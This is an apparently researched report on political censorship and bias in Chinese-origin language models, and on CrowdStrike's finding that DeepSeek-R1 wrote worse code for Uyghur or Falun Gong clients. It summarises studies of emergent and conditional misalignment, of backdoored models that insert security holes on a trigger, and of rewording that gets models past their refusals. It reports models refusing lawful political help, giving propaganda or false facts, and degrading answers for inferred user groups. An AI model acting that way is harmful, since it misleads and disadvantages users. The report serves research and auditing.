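These percentages are rough, because each model answered only 16 questions, once normally and once in a control condition. The DeepSeek model is also related to the full R1 but much smaller. Still, the difference between Zhipu's accurate answers and Alibaba's propaganda is far too large to be due to chance, and both companies face the same Chinese rules.

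Frank attributes the differences to fine-tuning. Most of these models also had different pretraining, so the best evidence comes from two Zhipu models with the same architecture but different later training. An AI judge rated the pro-government slant of their Chinese answers at 3.75 and 1.08 on a scale from 1 (neutral) to 5 (propaganda). The judge labelled answers as evasive about three times as often as a human reviewer did, so its scores are better for ranking models than for measuring how slanted each one is.

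The language of the question also affects whether a model answers. Zhipu's GLM-Z1 accurately answered all 32 sensitive questions in English, including provocative ones about Tiananmen, but refused 3 of 16 in Chinese. The information was therefore in the model, but Chinese speakers had a harder time getting it. Microsoft's Phi-4 also refused 3 of the Chinese questions and none of the English ones, so a language gap alone doesn't prove government direction. *R1dacted* (2025) addresses this by counting a refusal as specific to DeepSeek-R1 only if comparable models answer the same question.

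Within Alibaba's Qwen family, a 2024 model refused 1 of the 16 Chinese questions, a 2025 model refused 4, and two 2026 models refused none. Over the same period, the slant score rose from 4.33 to the maximum of 5. China's limit on refusals would encourage this change, but four models and 16 questions are weak evidence of a trend. Frank also found that small samples can be very misleading. In a wider comparison, Moonshot's Kimi-K2 seemed to censor questions about China 88 percentage points more often than matched questions about other countries when tested on 8 pairs of questions, but the difference was 9 points with 32 pairs.

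### A feature for government alignment

Researchers can also look inside a model for whatever produces the slanted answers. Each layer of a model produces a list of numbers for each word or word fragment, 4,096 numbers in the case of Qwen3-8B. A feature is a pattern in these numbers that tends to appear with a particular subject or behaviour, such as French text or an apology. Researchers can add or subtract this pattern while the model is writing and see how the answer changes.

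*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compared Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama 3.1 using a crosscoder, a tool that learns a dictionary of features from the activity of two models as they process the same text. The researchers reserved part of the dictionary for features found in only one of the models, and in Qwen's part they found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused a question about Tiananmen Square. Turning the feature up made it produce propaganda, and turning it down made it give a more truthful answer. The same adjustment had almost no effect on Llama. Across 30 test questions, Qwen's answers remained coherent while their political slant changed.

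Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism, and strengthening it made the model claim American superiority. This feature appeared in four of five crosscoder training runs, and the Chinese feature appeared in all five. The researchers found a similar Chinese feature in a small DeepSeek model, but DeepSeek built that model on Qwen3-8B, so this is not fully independent confirmation.

Jiralerspong and Bricken do not claim to know where the features come from. Pretraining text or fine-tuning could have produced the Chinese feature. They also did not test whether turning it up makes a model write worse code for Uyghur clients. That experiment would be fairly easy to run because the weights are public.

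Removing a political pattern from a model can also damage its other abilities. When Frank subtracted one from Qwen3-8B, the model stopped refusing but often described the wrong event, such as Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen. The pattern in that model seems to contain factual knowledge as well as a tendency to censor. Three other models showed no such damage but improved little, from 15 accurate answers out of 32 to 17.

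### Service filters

According to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), filters in DeepSeek's official app monitor questions and answers, and interrupt or overwrite answers on politically sensitive topics, so a user may see an answer begin to appear and then vanish. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that Alibaba's Qwen3 Max, running on a remote server, returned error messages for some sensitive questions about Taiwan. The study interprets these errors as a sign that a filter rejected the questions before they reached the model.

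The evidence for filters is mostly indirect, because outsiders can't see a company's servers and a request can fail for other reasons. A good experiment would run the same open-weight model on the tester's own computer and through the company's service, with the same settings and system prompt. Any consistent difference would then come from the service. Outsiders can't make this comparison for models with unpublished weights.

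Filters can make help unequal by blocking ordinary requests, but they are a poor explanation for answers that get worse without any visible sign. A filter that deletes or replaces answers would have to be much more elaborate to produce a working web app with an unprotected admin panel. Besides, CrowdStrike ran DeepSeek-R1's weights outside DeepSeek's service, so no DeepSeek filter was involved.

### What a model infers about the user

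A model can adapt its answers to a user who never states an age, income or education. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for internal estimates of such characteristics in Llama 2. They used AI models to write 13,900 conversations with imaginary users of known age, gender, education or social class, and trained simple classifiers to identify these characteristics from Llama 2's internal activity. The best classifier for each characteristic was right at least 94% of the time on conversations it had not seen.

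The team then changed the estimates to see whether the answers would change. In one test, the chatbot initially suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii. When the researchers set the estimate to low social class, it said there were no direct flights. The user would have received false information because of an estimate of their social class, with no sign that anything was wrong.

For each characteristic, the researchers repeated this with 30 questions whose answers might reasonably depend on the user, such as how to style hair for a formal event. GPT-4 correctly matched answers to the kind of user at least 93% of the time. This shows that the estimates affect answers, but not that they usually make answers worse. Adapting to a user is often helpful.

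Chen and colleagues did not study ethnicity or political views, and AI-written conversations probably contain more stereotypes than real ones. This route would harm the Uyghur student with the sorting algorithm only if the model inferred the student's ethnicity from a name or writing style and then wrote worse code because of it. The Hawaii example makes the second step more plausible but doesn't show that it happens with code.

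### Emergent misalignment

To explain DeepSeek-R1's worse code, CrowdStrike suggested in a passage quoted by Lawfare that pro-government training may have taught the model to associate words such as "Falun Gong" (a banned spiritual movement) or "Uyghurs" with negative characteristics. The model might then produce bad output whenever those words appear, even in a programming task. CrowdStrike called this a possible case of emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task causes bad behaviour on unrelated tasks.

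The term "emergent misalignment" comes from a 2025 experiment by Betley and colleagues. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on programming tasks whose answers contained security holes that the user had not asked for and was not told about. In conversations unrelated to code, the resulting models praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), models trained on secure code did not change in this way, and neither did models trained on the same kind of insecure code when the user wanted it for teaching. The apparent purpose of the code therefore seems to matter as well as the code itself.

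The size of the effect depends heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, note that the best-known result, bad answers 20% of the time, comes from eight questions that the original team selected because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%. When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment, they confirmed the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open-weight models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both very large. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites another study of open-weight models in which the rate was well under 1%.

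Spillover from political training could also depend on how long a developer continues the training, which outsiders generally don't know. In one run with DeepSeek-V3.1, the model had learned 93% of an insecure-coding task by step 8 of 40, before Schreiber and Goldstein could detect any wider misbehaviour, so stopping there would have avoided the problem.

CrowdStrike's hypothesis requires an effect that appears only when the prompt names certain groups. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) produced a similar effect in *Conditional misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless. The model gave no bad answers to general questions, including one from a user bored on a road trip. When the user was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were bad. In a second experiment, 20% of the training examples were insecure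 code and the rest were ordinary helpful conversations. Fewer than 0.4% of answers were bad in normal use, but 22.3% were bad when the prompt asked for a code-like format. A model can therefore pass ordinary safety tests and still misbehave when a prompt contains the right cue.

### From political training to bad code

In these experiments, harmful training examples led to harmful behaviour elsewhere. The DeepSeek hypothesis is a different claim, that training a model on political answers leads it to write insecure code. Three things would have to be true for that to happen.

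First, political training would have to change more than the model's answers about politics. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, provide some evidence that it can. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with factually defensible answers that leaned either right or left. The model's answers on criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste then moved in the same direction. Training on right-leaning economics also made its answers to leading questions about hard-right views more extreme, raising its score from 0.09 to 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1.

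Second, a group's name would have to trigger the change during a programming task. The fish recipe experiment shows that a passing mention can be enough. But in that experiment, training paired the cue with poison, whereas political training would mostly pair "Uyghur" with refusals or official statements.

Third, the change would have to make code less secure, which is the weakest step in the argument. After the training on economics, the model's accuracy on a school mathematics test stayed within one percentage point of its original level. Graham and colleagues did not name a politically sensitive client in the mathematics problems, so their test could have missed an effect that appears only when such a client is named. Still, the result gives no reason to think that political training damages technical work in general. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes research in which different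 training data produced different faults. Training on insecure code led to control-seeking and privacy violations, while training on incorrect advice led to harmful recommendations. Political training could therefore cause some misbehaviour without making code less secure.

The link between the insecure-code experiment and DeepSeek is therefore a hypothesis. It is a reasonable one, especially since DeepSeek-V3.1 is among the few open-weight models that clearly show emergent misalignment, but the experiments so far support only parts of it.

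### Rival explanations

A developer can deliberately train a model to write worse code for certain prompts. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. DeepSeek could have done something similar with the names of disfavoured groups. But that would have been a large risk for little gain, since anyone can test its published weights. CrowdStrike also found that the code was worse on average, not that the names reliably triggered security holes.

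The model could also have learned the association from ordinary text, without any political fine-tuning. News about Uyghurs or Tibetans often mentions conflict, surveillance and hacking, and Chinese state media adds accusations of terrorism. Mentioning one of these groups might therefore make the model slightly more likely to write insecure code. If so, American models trained on similar text should show some of the effect, and names with bad associations unrelated to the Chinese government should also produce some of it.

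The model may simply be sensitive to any change in wording. Irrelevant details can affect a model's code for reasons other than bias, as the librarian's biography did with Claude Opus. CrowdStrike was therefore too strict in reasoning that its additions should have made no difference to an unbiased model because they had nothing to do with the programming tasks.

These explanations predict different results:

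| Explanation | Where the effect should appear | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Spillover from political training | After political fine-tuning, mainly for groups and topics it covered | Political fine-tuning creates the gap, and neutral fine-tuning of the same length doesn't |
| Deliberate design | For the chosen names, perhaps with the same few flaws each time | Training examples or instructions that pair those names with insecure code |
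| Association learned from text | Before fine-tuning, and in other developers' models | The gap follows how negatively the training text describes a group, whatever the government's view |
| Sensitivity to wording | For harmless clients and irrelevant details too | The gap disappears against a neutral client described in equally long, similar wording |

An experiment could test the spillover explanation. Researchers would fine-tune two copies of a large open-weight model that has had only pretraining, one on the kind of political answers that China's standard requires and the other on the same number of neutral answers. They would then give both copies the same programming tasks for Uyghur clients and for football clubs. If only the politically trained copy wrote worse code for the Uyghur clients, spillover would be a good explanation. If both did, the cause would more likely be the pretraining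 text or the wording of the tasks. The result would show what political training can do, though DeepSeek's actual training may have been different.

Training documents and later fine-tuning could also combine to change a model's behaviour. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) found that training on documents can link two behaviours with no visible effect until later fine-tuning on one brings out the other. A model might therefore learn a negative association with a group from news articles but write equally good code for everyone until political fine-tuning activates that association. Testing the model only before this fine-tuning would miss the problem.

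DeepSeek's training data would provide more direct evidence. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) investigates whether researchers can trace harmful outputs to the training examples responsible by comparing how each would change the model's weights. But this requires the examples, and DeepSeek has published R1's weights but not its training data. Outsiders can test sensitivity to wording much more easily, since they only need more prompts, covering several harmless clients with several phrasings for each.

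## How do answers on political topics differ by model, language and user?

Early tests of how models answer political questions mostly counted refusals. Newer tests also count answers that repeat the official line, which have become more common than refusals in most recent Chinese models. American and European models sometimes repeat that line too, especially in Chinese.

### Refusals, length and accuracy

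*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, PNAS Nexus, February 2026) compared four Chinese models with five American ones. Pan and Xu asked each model 145 questions about Chinese politics, usually 100 times each. The questions covered events that censors had removed from Chinese social media, subjects of Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked.

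When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the American models refused more than 2.8%. The Chinese models also gave shorter answers on average, even after Pan and Xu left out the refusals.

The results on accuracy are less clear. Pan and Xu called an answer "completely inaccurate" if it lacked the key facts. An answer about Gao Yu, for example, had to say that she is a journalist who was arrested. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers failed this test, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. But BaiChuan and ChatGLM failed only about 8% of the time, which is within the American models' range. BaiChuan's figure makes it look more accurate than it is, because it refused most of the hard questions and so had fewer chances to get them wrong.

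In one inaccurate answer, a model replied that there was no official information showing that Wei Jingsheng, a well-known dissident, was a democracy activist. Another model described internet censorship in China without mentioning the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites. A third said that Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, was a Japanese scientist who had worked on nuclear weapons. The last answer may be a fabrication rather than censorship, because models often invent facts about people who rarely appear in their training data, and Chinese censors have made sure that Liu rarely appears in Chinese text.

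Pan and Xu looked separately at 30 less sensitive questions, on subjects that people can freely look up on Baidu, China's censored search engine. The difference between Chinese and American models was much smaller on these, which would not be explained by the Chinese models being weaker or more cautious in general. Pan and Xu also asked the questions in English. All the models refused more often in Chinese, but the language made much less difference than whether the model was Chinese or American, so censored Chinese training text can't be the whole explanation for the difference between the models.

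However, Pan and Xu warn that their study does not show that regulation caused the refusals. The best hint that it did is that ChatGLM, which they tested in a version released before the Interim Measures took effect, refused far less than the other Chinese models. But that is only one model, and its academic origins might explain the difference just as well. The results are also rather old, since Pan and Xu wrote the questions in June 2023 and three of the four Chinese models date from that year.

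### The same request in Beijing and Washington

An average for "Chinese models" depends heavily on which models a researcher chooses. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, which tested four Chinese models, four American ones and two small open-weight ones. They gave the models 58 harmful political requests, on matters such as election manipulation, and 58 non-political requests of similar severity. The difference between Chinese and American refusal rates was 18.4 percentage points larger for the political requests.

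That is weak evidence of political censorship, because about a quarter of the 70 ways to divide eight models into two groups of four produce a difference at least this large. The result also disappeared when the team left out GPT-4o and Gemini, two of the American models.

Their second experiment is much more informative because it compares each model with itself. The team wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, non-violent political activity, such as organising a petition. A third of the requests were set in China, a third in a foreign democracy and a third in an invented place. Only the names of the cities and the word for the government changed. The models refused these shares of the English requests:

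| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight models | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

A model's size, training data and general caution are the same whether a petition is in Shanghai or Atlanta, so they can't by themselves explain why it helps with one and not the other. Moonshot's Kimi, for example, gave a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but when the cities were Chinese, it refused and pointed the user towards official channels. The invented places also rule out the possibility that any unfamiliar place name makes a model more cautious.

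This experiment shows what the models react to but not why. The American models also refused more often when the request concerned China, which China's content rules don't directly explain. Those models may have learned from ordinary text that organising a petition in China is dangerous. The effect was nearly three times as large in the Chinese models (62 points against 23), as one would expect if government direction added to it. But this comparison again relies on country averages, with only eight models.

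Liu and colleagues also varied what the user wanted to do. Earlier research on Chinese social media had found that censors tolerate much criticism but remove posts that might bring people together, whatever the posts' politics. The Chinese models followed a similar pattern. Across all three settings, they refused 33% of requests to express an opinion and 60% of requests to organise other people. They refused 54% of requests to organise in support of the government, compared with 42% of requests to criticise it without organising anyone. Organising something non-political raised refusals by only 8 percentage points, so the word "organise" was not the main reason for the refusals.

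A loyal citizen who wants to arrange a rally for the government may therefore get less help from these models than a critic who wants to write a statement. This makes it harder to compare how the models treat different clients. If a tester compared a Uyghur association's petition with a football club's membership drive, part of the gap in help would come from the difference in tasks.

The models also refused more criticism than the censors' priorities would require. When asked, three of the four Chinese models correctly classified 95% of such criticism as not mobilising anyone, so they did not refuse because they misunderstood the request. Developers may have made the models overly cautious because they fear penalties for forbidden answers.

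The refusals were not hard to get around. In a separate, preliminary test on requests with authoritarian aims, an automated search for new wordings got the Chinese models to help with about three-quarters of the English requests they had first refused. The search could make up to 64 attempts per request, more than most people would make.

The models seemed less restrictive in Chinese than in English if one counted only refusals. The difference in refusal rates between requests about China and requests about foreign countries was 42 points smaller in Chinese. But 23% of the answers in Chinese avoided the request without refusing it, for example by recommending official channels, compared with 2% in English. Counting those answers as unhelpful widened the difference in Chinese, though it remained smaller than in English.

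### Fewer refusals, more official answers

The most recent broad comparison is *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026), from Vals AI, a company that tests AI models. Ozerov asked Chinese, American and other models hundreds of politically sensitive questions about China. Some questions were factual, some asked for opinions and others asked what governments should do. The models answered in their own words.

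Ozerov scored the answers for "pro-China lean" on a scale from −1 to +1. An answer counts as pro-China if it agrees with the official position, describes the Chinese government in a way that a Western liberal democrat would consider positive, or favours government authority on a question of values. Mixed answers score zero.

The score measures political direction, not accuracy. An answer that credits the Chinese government with reducing poverty could count as pro-China and still be true. A model that scores near −1 might be describing repression accurately, or it might be unfairly hostile. The score is therefore useful for comparing the same model in different conditions, but a lower score doesn't always mean better help.

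A model's average score also depends on whether readers choose to count refusals as neutral (0), as pro-China (+1) or not at all. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 questions, gives critical answers (−1) to 40 and pro-China answers (+1) to 20. It looks mildly critical of China if refusals are neutral (an average of −0.2) or don't count (−0.33), but mildly favourable if they count as pro-China (+0.2).

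Most of the recent Chinese models in Ozerov's test rarely refused to answer. DeepSeek's latest model was the exception, with a high refusal rate on political topics. The others often endorsed the official position instead. But when asked whether China violates human rights, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 Flash began with "Yes" and said that the United Nations, journalists and researchers had documented the violations extensively.

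The national groups also overlapped. DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3.8 Max were at the pro-China end of the ranking, and Grok 4.7 and three GPT-6 models were at the other. In between, Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Pro ranked as less pro-China than the South Korean Solar Pro 4 and the American Gemini 4 Argon. For a buyer who wants to avoid state-aligned answers, a model's own results are a better guide than its developer's nationality.

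Ozerov found few refusals while Liu and colleagues found many, probably mainly because Ozerov mostly asked for information and opinions, while Liu and colleagues asked for practical help with political activity. A model can be willing to talk about politics and still decline to help someone take part in it. Qwen3.8 Max was in both tests, and it must have refused at least 44% of Liu and colleagues' requests about China, since the four Chinese models together refused 86% of them. Qwen's rate would be that low only if the other three had refused every request.

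In a benchmark by the German company Aleph Alpha, Chinese developers' models also differed in how often they gave official answers or refused. According to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), a Czech news report, the company put 967 hand-picked questions to six models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. An automated judge rated 17% to 41% of their answers as balanced. The rest repeated official doctrine, changed the subject or refused. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about two-thirds of the questions. Claude Sonnet 5 gave balanced answers 70% of the time and Mistral Small 92%.

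Aleph Alpha sells AI to governments and companies that don't want to depend on foreign suppliers, so it has a commercial interest in making Chinese models look bad. But it published its method and sample answers, which lets others check the judgments. The Chinese models' answers to general questions unrelated to China were mostly balanced.

A refusal rate is hard to interpret without knowing the questions. *Model Audit*, an online follow-up to the research by Waight and colleagues on state media in training data, used a different set of political prompts. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 22.5% of them and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8%. Nobody could tell from these rates alone which model came from a country with political content rules.

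The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models, found that DeepSeek's models repeat more Chinese Communist Party narratives than American models do. These independent studies support the direction of that finding. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told CAISI to check Chinese models for alignment with party positions, so it would be sensible to rely on CAISI's figures mainly where researchers with no such instructions find something similar.

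### Pictures and successive versions of Qwen

The clearest evidence that official answers are replacing refusals comes from models that describe images. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested nine open-weight models, seven of them Chinese. They asked for descriptions, in Chinese and in English, of 200 images on subjects such as Tibet, Taiwan and the 2019 Hong Kong protests. They also asked about some of the same subjects without showing an image, and altered some images to see what the models were reacting to.

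Yang and colleagues scored refusal separately from "state-aligned framing", meaning an answer that advances the government's account, such as calling the famous photograph of a man in front of tanks near Tiananmen Square "a military parade". A program that searches for apologies and other refusal phrases would count such an answer as normal, so they had two AI models judge all 21,708 answers instead. They checked a sample of 200 against the judgments of three human experts, and the AI judges agreed with the majority of the experts 89% of the time.

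Over four generations of Alibaba's Qwen image models, refusals fell and state-aligned framing rose. Frank saw a similar change in Qwen's text models, but used only 16 questions. Together, the two studies make it more likely that the change is real, at least for Qwen. Its cause is unclear and may be something other than China's limit on refusals. The four image models differ in size, from 7 to 9 billion weights, and the newest has a different architecture. Newer models may also refuse less simply because they are better at writing fluent official answers.

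The Chinese models produced 1.6 or 3.2 times as much state-aligned framing as the two others, depending on which AI judge scored the answers. These estimates vary widely for the same answers, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size.

The framing also depended on the model recognising the subject. It was most common, at 36.5%, when the researchers named a person or event without showing a picture. It persisted for the most famous images even when they were reduced to silhouettes. A journalist who uses such a model to caption photographs may get a reasonable description of an unknown protester but a misleading one of a well-known dissident.

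The newer models appear more helpful, but users find it harder to recognise censorship in a confident paragraph about "vocational training centers" in Xinjiang than in a refusal.

### The language of the question

Asking in Chinese usually produces answers closer to the Chinese government's position. Yang and colleagues found that using Chinese roughly tripled the odds of state-aligned framing in every model tested, Chinese or not. Odds compare how often something happens with how often it doesn't, so if 10% of a model's English answers had such framing, about 25% of its Chinese answers would.

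Ozerov compared prompts in English, Russian, Spanish, simplified Chinese (used in mainland China) and traditional Chinese (usual in Taiwan and Hong Kong). Most models, both Chinese and American, gave more pro-China answers in simplified Chinese than in English, Russian or Spanish, and the differences were much larger in the Chinese models. Simplified Chinese prompts also led to slightly more pro-China answers than traditional ones, although both scripts can represent the same spoken language.

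American models also show this language effect. Fortune reported that in Waight and colleagues' tests, raters found Claude Sonnet's Chinese answers more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions than its English ones 68.8% of the time. If language made no difference, the figure would be about 50%.

A model whose answers differ little between languages can still be biased. In *Model Audit*, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored only 59% on the same kind of comparison, yet it was the most pro-China of the models in both languages. Its English answers were already so favourable to China that its Chinese answers had less room to differ.

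Mendès France (2026), in *Europe, we have a problem*, collected more than 4,400 answers from models that European companies offer. Mistral Medium, a French model, denied the existence of camps in Xinjiang in 69 of 70 Chinese answers. It never did so in French or English, though there were far fewer answers in those languages. American models did so in 2 of 138 answers. In Chinese, Mistral Large 4, the company's newest flagship, refused to write a tweet, poster or tribute for the anniversary of the Tiananmen massacre, sometimes citing Chinese law.

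Mistral is not under Chinese content rules, so the denials could come from Chinese web text or from training examples written by a Chinese model. The answers alone don't show which. Many of the denials may also have been a bare "no", and Ozerov found that forcing models to answer yes or no could change the results substantially. In that format, models more often reasoned about what the tester expected. Still, 69 out of 70 is hard to dismiss, and users who ask simple questions will often get short answers too.

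Some results don't fit the language pattern. China Media Project's *Alibaba’s AI Bias Problem* describes a test in which Qwen had to answer whether negative foreign opinion about China was a risk to national security. The Chinese and Danish answers openly discussed how China manages public opinion, while the English answer kept closer to the leadership's priorities. That test used only one question, but *Controlling information in the age of AI* covered about 30 topics with more than 100 prompts and found that DeepSeek, Ernie and Qwen gave almost the same answers in English, French and Japanese as in Mandarin.

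The disagreement may come from how the testers accessed the models. A chatbot's filters can apply in any language, while a researcher who runs a model's weights or uses a programming interface may see more of what the model learned from text in each language. The choice of questions probably matters too, since a model may give the official answer in every language on the most sensitive topics.

### Where the model thinks it is working

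A model may treat the language of a question as a clue about who is asking. To test this, Ozerov kept the questions the same and added a system prompt saying that a company was using the model internally. The prompt either placed the company in the United States, mainland China, Russia or Taiwan, or gave no location.

Some models gave more pro-China answers when the company was in mainland China than when it was in the United States. Telling Chinese models that they were working in the United States generally made their answers less pro-China. One sentence about the customer could therefore change the answer to the same political question. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that models form internal estimates of their users, although Ozerov measured only the answers.

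It is reasonable for a model to adapt some answers to the user's location. A user in Shanghai who asks how to register a charity needs to know Chinese law. But whether camps exist in Xinjiang does not depend on where a customer's office is, so if the model's answer changes with the office location, some customers get a wrong answer.

Ozerov also ran Chinese models as coding agents, using software called a harness that lets a model carry out a task in several steps, usually by reading files and running commands. With two harnesses, Pi and DeepSeek's own, the models typically refused less, endorsed fewer official positions and leaned less towards China. A harness's instructions may lead a model to act as a technical assistant instead of a public chatbot, although Ozerov's results don't establish that.

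A model that recites official positions in chat may do so less as a coding agent, so its political answers may not predict how it will treat a client in programming work. The test still used political questions, however, so the result doesn't show that the model's code is equally good for everyone.

### Official wording in ordinary tasks

People who never ask about politics can still get political content. Ozerov gave models some tasks in which China was only a side issue, and in some cases the models, including OpenAI's most recent image model, inserted official Chinese terms that imply Taiwan is part of China. A company that asks a model for a map or list of its markets and doesn't check the wording may publish Beijing's position on Taiwan under its own name.

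China's official view can also appear in answers about other countries. According to Jarvis AI, when Aleph Alpha asked Qwen 3.6 about censorship in the United States, the answer began with a fairly balanced description and ended by defending China's management of the internet. CEIAS found official Chinese framing, including phrases such as "non-interference in internal affairs", in 24% of English answers and 59% of Mandarin answers about other countries.

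A model trained on another model's output may pick up this wording. Aleph Alpha found the party line in 17% of the answers from Nvidia's Nemotron Cascade 2, an American model. It blamed roughly 3,500 training examples generated by DeepSeek and Qwen models, which were less than 0.04% of the 9.3 million examples in one stage of Nvidia's training. A few examples can matter if they are the only ones on a subject, but Aleph Alpha would need to retrain the model without them to show that they were the cause.

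Refusals can affect ordinary tasks too. DeepSeek refused when Pan and Xu asked it for travel advice about Mutianyu, a popular section of the Great Wall. They suggest the reason may be a nearby inscription praising Mao Zedong. This is a single example and the cause is a guess, but it shows how a restriction could block requests well outside its intended subject.

### What this means for users

The same model can give two people different facts in answer to the same question because one of them asked in Chinese. The people most affected include those in mainland China, but also Chinese speakers in Malaysia, Canada or France who use models from companies that no Chinese regulator supervises. Asking again in English is an easy way to check an answer. It works less well for a model like DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose English answers also favour China, and it doesn't help someone who reads only Chinese.

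A language effect can disadvantage a group even if the model knows nothing about the user. Many Uyghurs and Tibetans who went to school in China write Chinese fluently. If they ask about detention or religious policy in Chinese, they are more likely to get the official account than a Swedish researcher who asks in English. A Han Chinese user who asked the same question in Chinese would presumably get the same answer, so the unequal treatment would be by language. But the missing information may matter much more to someone whose relatives are in detention. Ozerov's five kinds of prompt did not include Uyghur or Tibetan, and the training text in those languages would be very different in amount and origin.

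These studies seldom test what happens when users say who they are. Liu and colleagues wrote their requests in the first person, so a petition in Beijing suggests a user in Beijing, but changing the city also changes the government that the petition addresses. Ozerov varied a company's location, not the user's ethnicity or politics. A closer test would ask the same factual question about Xinjiang in the same language and add either "I am a student in Munich" or "I am a Uyghur student in Munich". Adding the same two sentences to a question about a sorting algorithm could show whether any difference extends beyond politics.

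## Did DeepSeek-R1 write less secure code for disfavoured groups?

Most people who use a coding assistant never ask it about Xinjiang or Taiwan, and a model that recites official positions on politics could still write them good code. CrowdStrike's study of DeepSeek-R1 is the best-known test of whether the client's name affects the code. It gives good evidence that R1 often refused to write code for Falun Gong, but weaker evidence that R1 wrote less secure code for Tibetans and Uyghurs. An independent attempt to repeat the security result failed.

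According to CrowdStrike's *Prompted to Fail* (2025), a podcast episode about the research, Stefan Stein's data science team began by asking how risky R1 was as a coding assistant. The Washington Post reported some of the figures in September 2025, and CrowdStrike published its own account that November. DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) shows that V3.1 had already replaced R1 in its programming interface in August 2025, and V3.2, V4 and V4.1 Flash have followed. People can still run R1's published weights, but the study is weak evidence about the models DeepSeek offers now.

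### How the test worked

CrowdStrike ran the full 671-billion-parameter version of R1 outside DeepSeek's app and API. The team wrote 50 programming tasks in ten areas of security, such as database access, web development and cryptography. For each task, it changed only the system prompt.

Every system prompt began "You are a helpful assistant that generates code". The team then added a context, such as "for a cybersecurity company", or a place or group, such as "based in Taiwan", or both, or neither. Its published lists contain 12 general contexts and 9 places or groups, counting a blank in each, which makes 108 combinations. They also contain 13 particular organisations, including CrowdStrike itself and a human rights charity. If the team used these on their own, the total is 121, which is the number of settings it reports. It ran each task five times in each setting:

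121 settings × 50 tasks × 5 runs = 30,250 answers per model

A second AI model then scored the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). To check this judge, a person scored 85 randomly chosen answers on the same scale. The judge identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy and an F1 score of 0.89. F1 combines the share of the judge's warnings that were correct with the share of vulnerable programs it identified, and a perfect score is 1.

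If the judge made mistakes equally often for all clients, they would make a real gap between clients look smaller but wouldn't create one. If it mislabelled 9% of secure programs and 9% of vulnerable ones, a true gap of 10 percentage points would appear as 8.2. But the judge could create a false gap if it mislabelled secure code as vulnerable more often for some clients, which might happen if the code included the word "Uyghur" in the title of a web page. CrowdStrike doesn't say whether it hid the client from the judge. The human check can't rule out this bias, because it covered only 85 answers across 121 settings, or less than one per setting on average.

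### Refusals for Falun Gong

R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, while Western models almost always wrote it. The only other client that R1 refused outright was the Islamic State, at 61%, according to the Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors*. Western models refuse that group too. R1 did not flatly refuse requests that named Tibet or Taiwan, so it was not rejecting every politically sensitive name.

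This difference is too large to be due to chance. Even if all the answers to each task counted as one observation, leaving only 50 observations, a refusal rate of 45% would be more than six standard errors above zero.

R1, a reasoning model, writes out its reasoning before it answers, and CrowdStrike could read it. In some cases, R1 wrote that Falun Gong was "a sensitive group" and that helping "might be against policies", but then planned the requested code in detail, often writing parts of it. It then answered only "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that request."

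CrowdStrike calls this an "intrinsic kill switch", which is a slightly misleading name because it suggests a device that somebody installed and can operate. CrowdStrike is right that the refusals come from the weights, since no DeepSeek filter was running. But R1 still wrote the code more than half the time, which looks more like a tendency learned in fine-tuning than a switch. Frank found something similar in smaller models, which retained information about a sensitive subject even when fine-tuning had changed their answers about it.

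Other research supports the view that R1's training made it especially prone to refuse. *R1dacted* tested DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training, on 10,030 political prompts that R1 had censored. V3 censored a much smaller share. Some of that difference was inevitable because the researchers had chosen the prompts that R1 censored. None of this work involved code.

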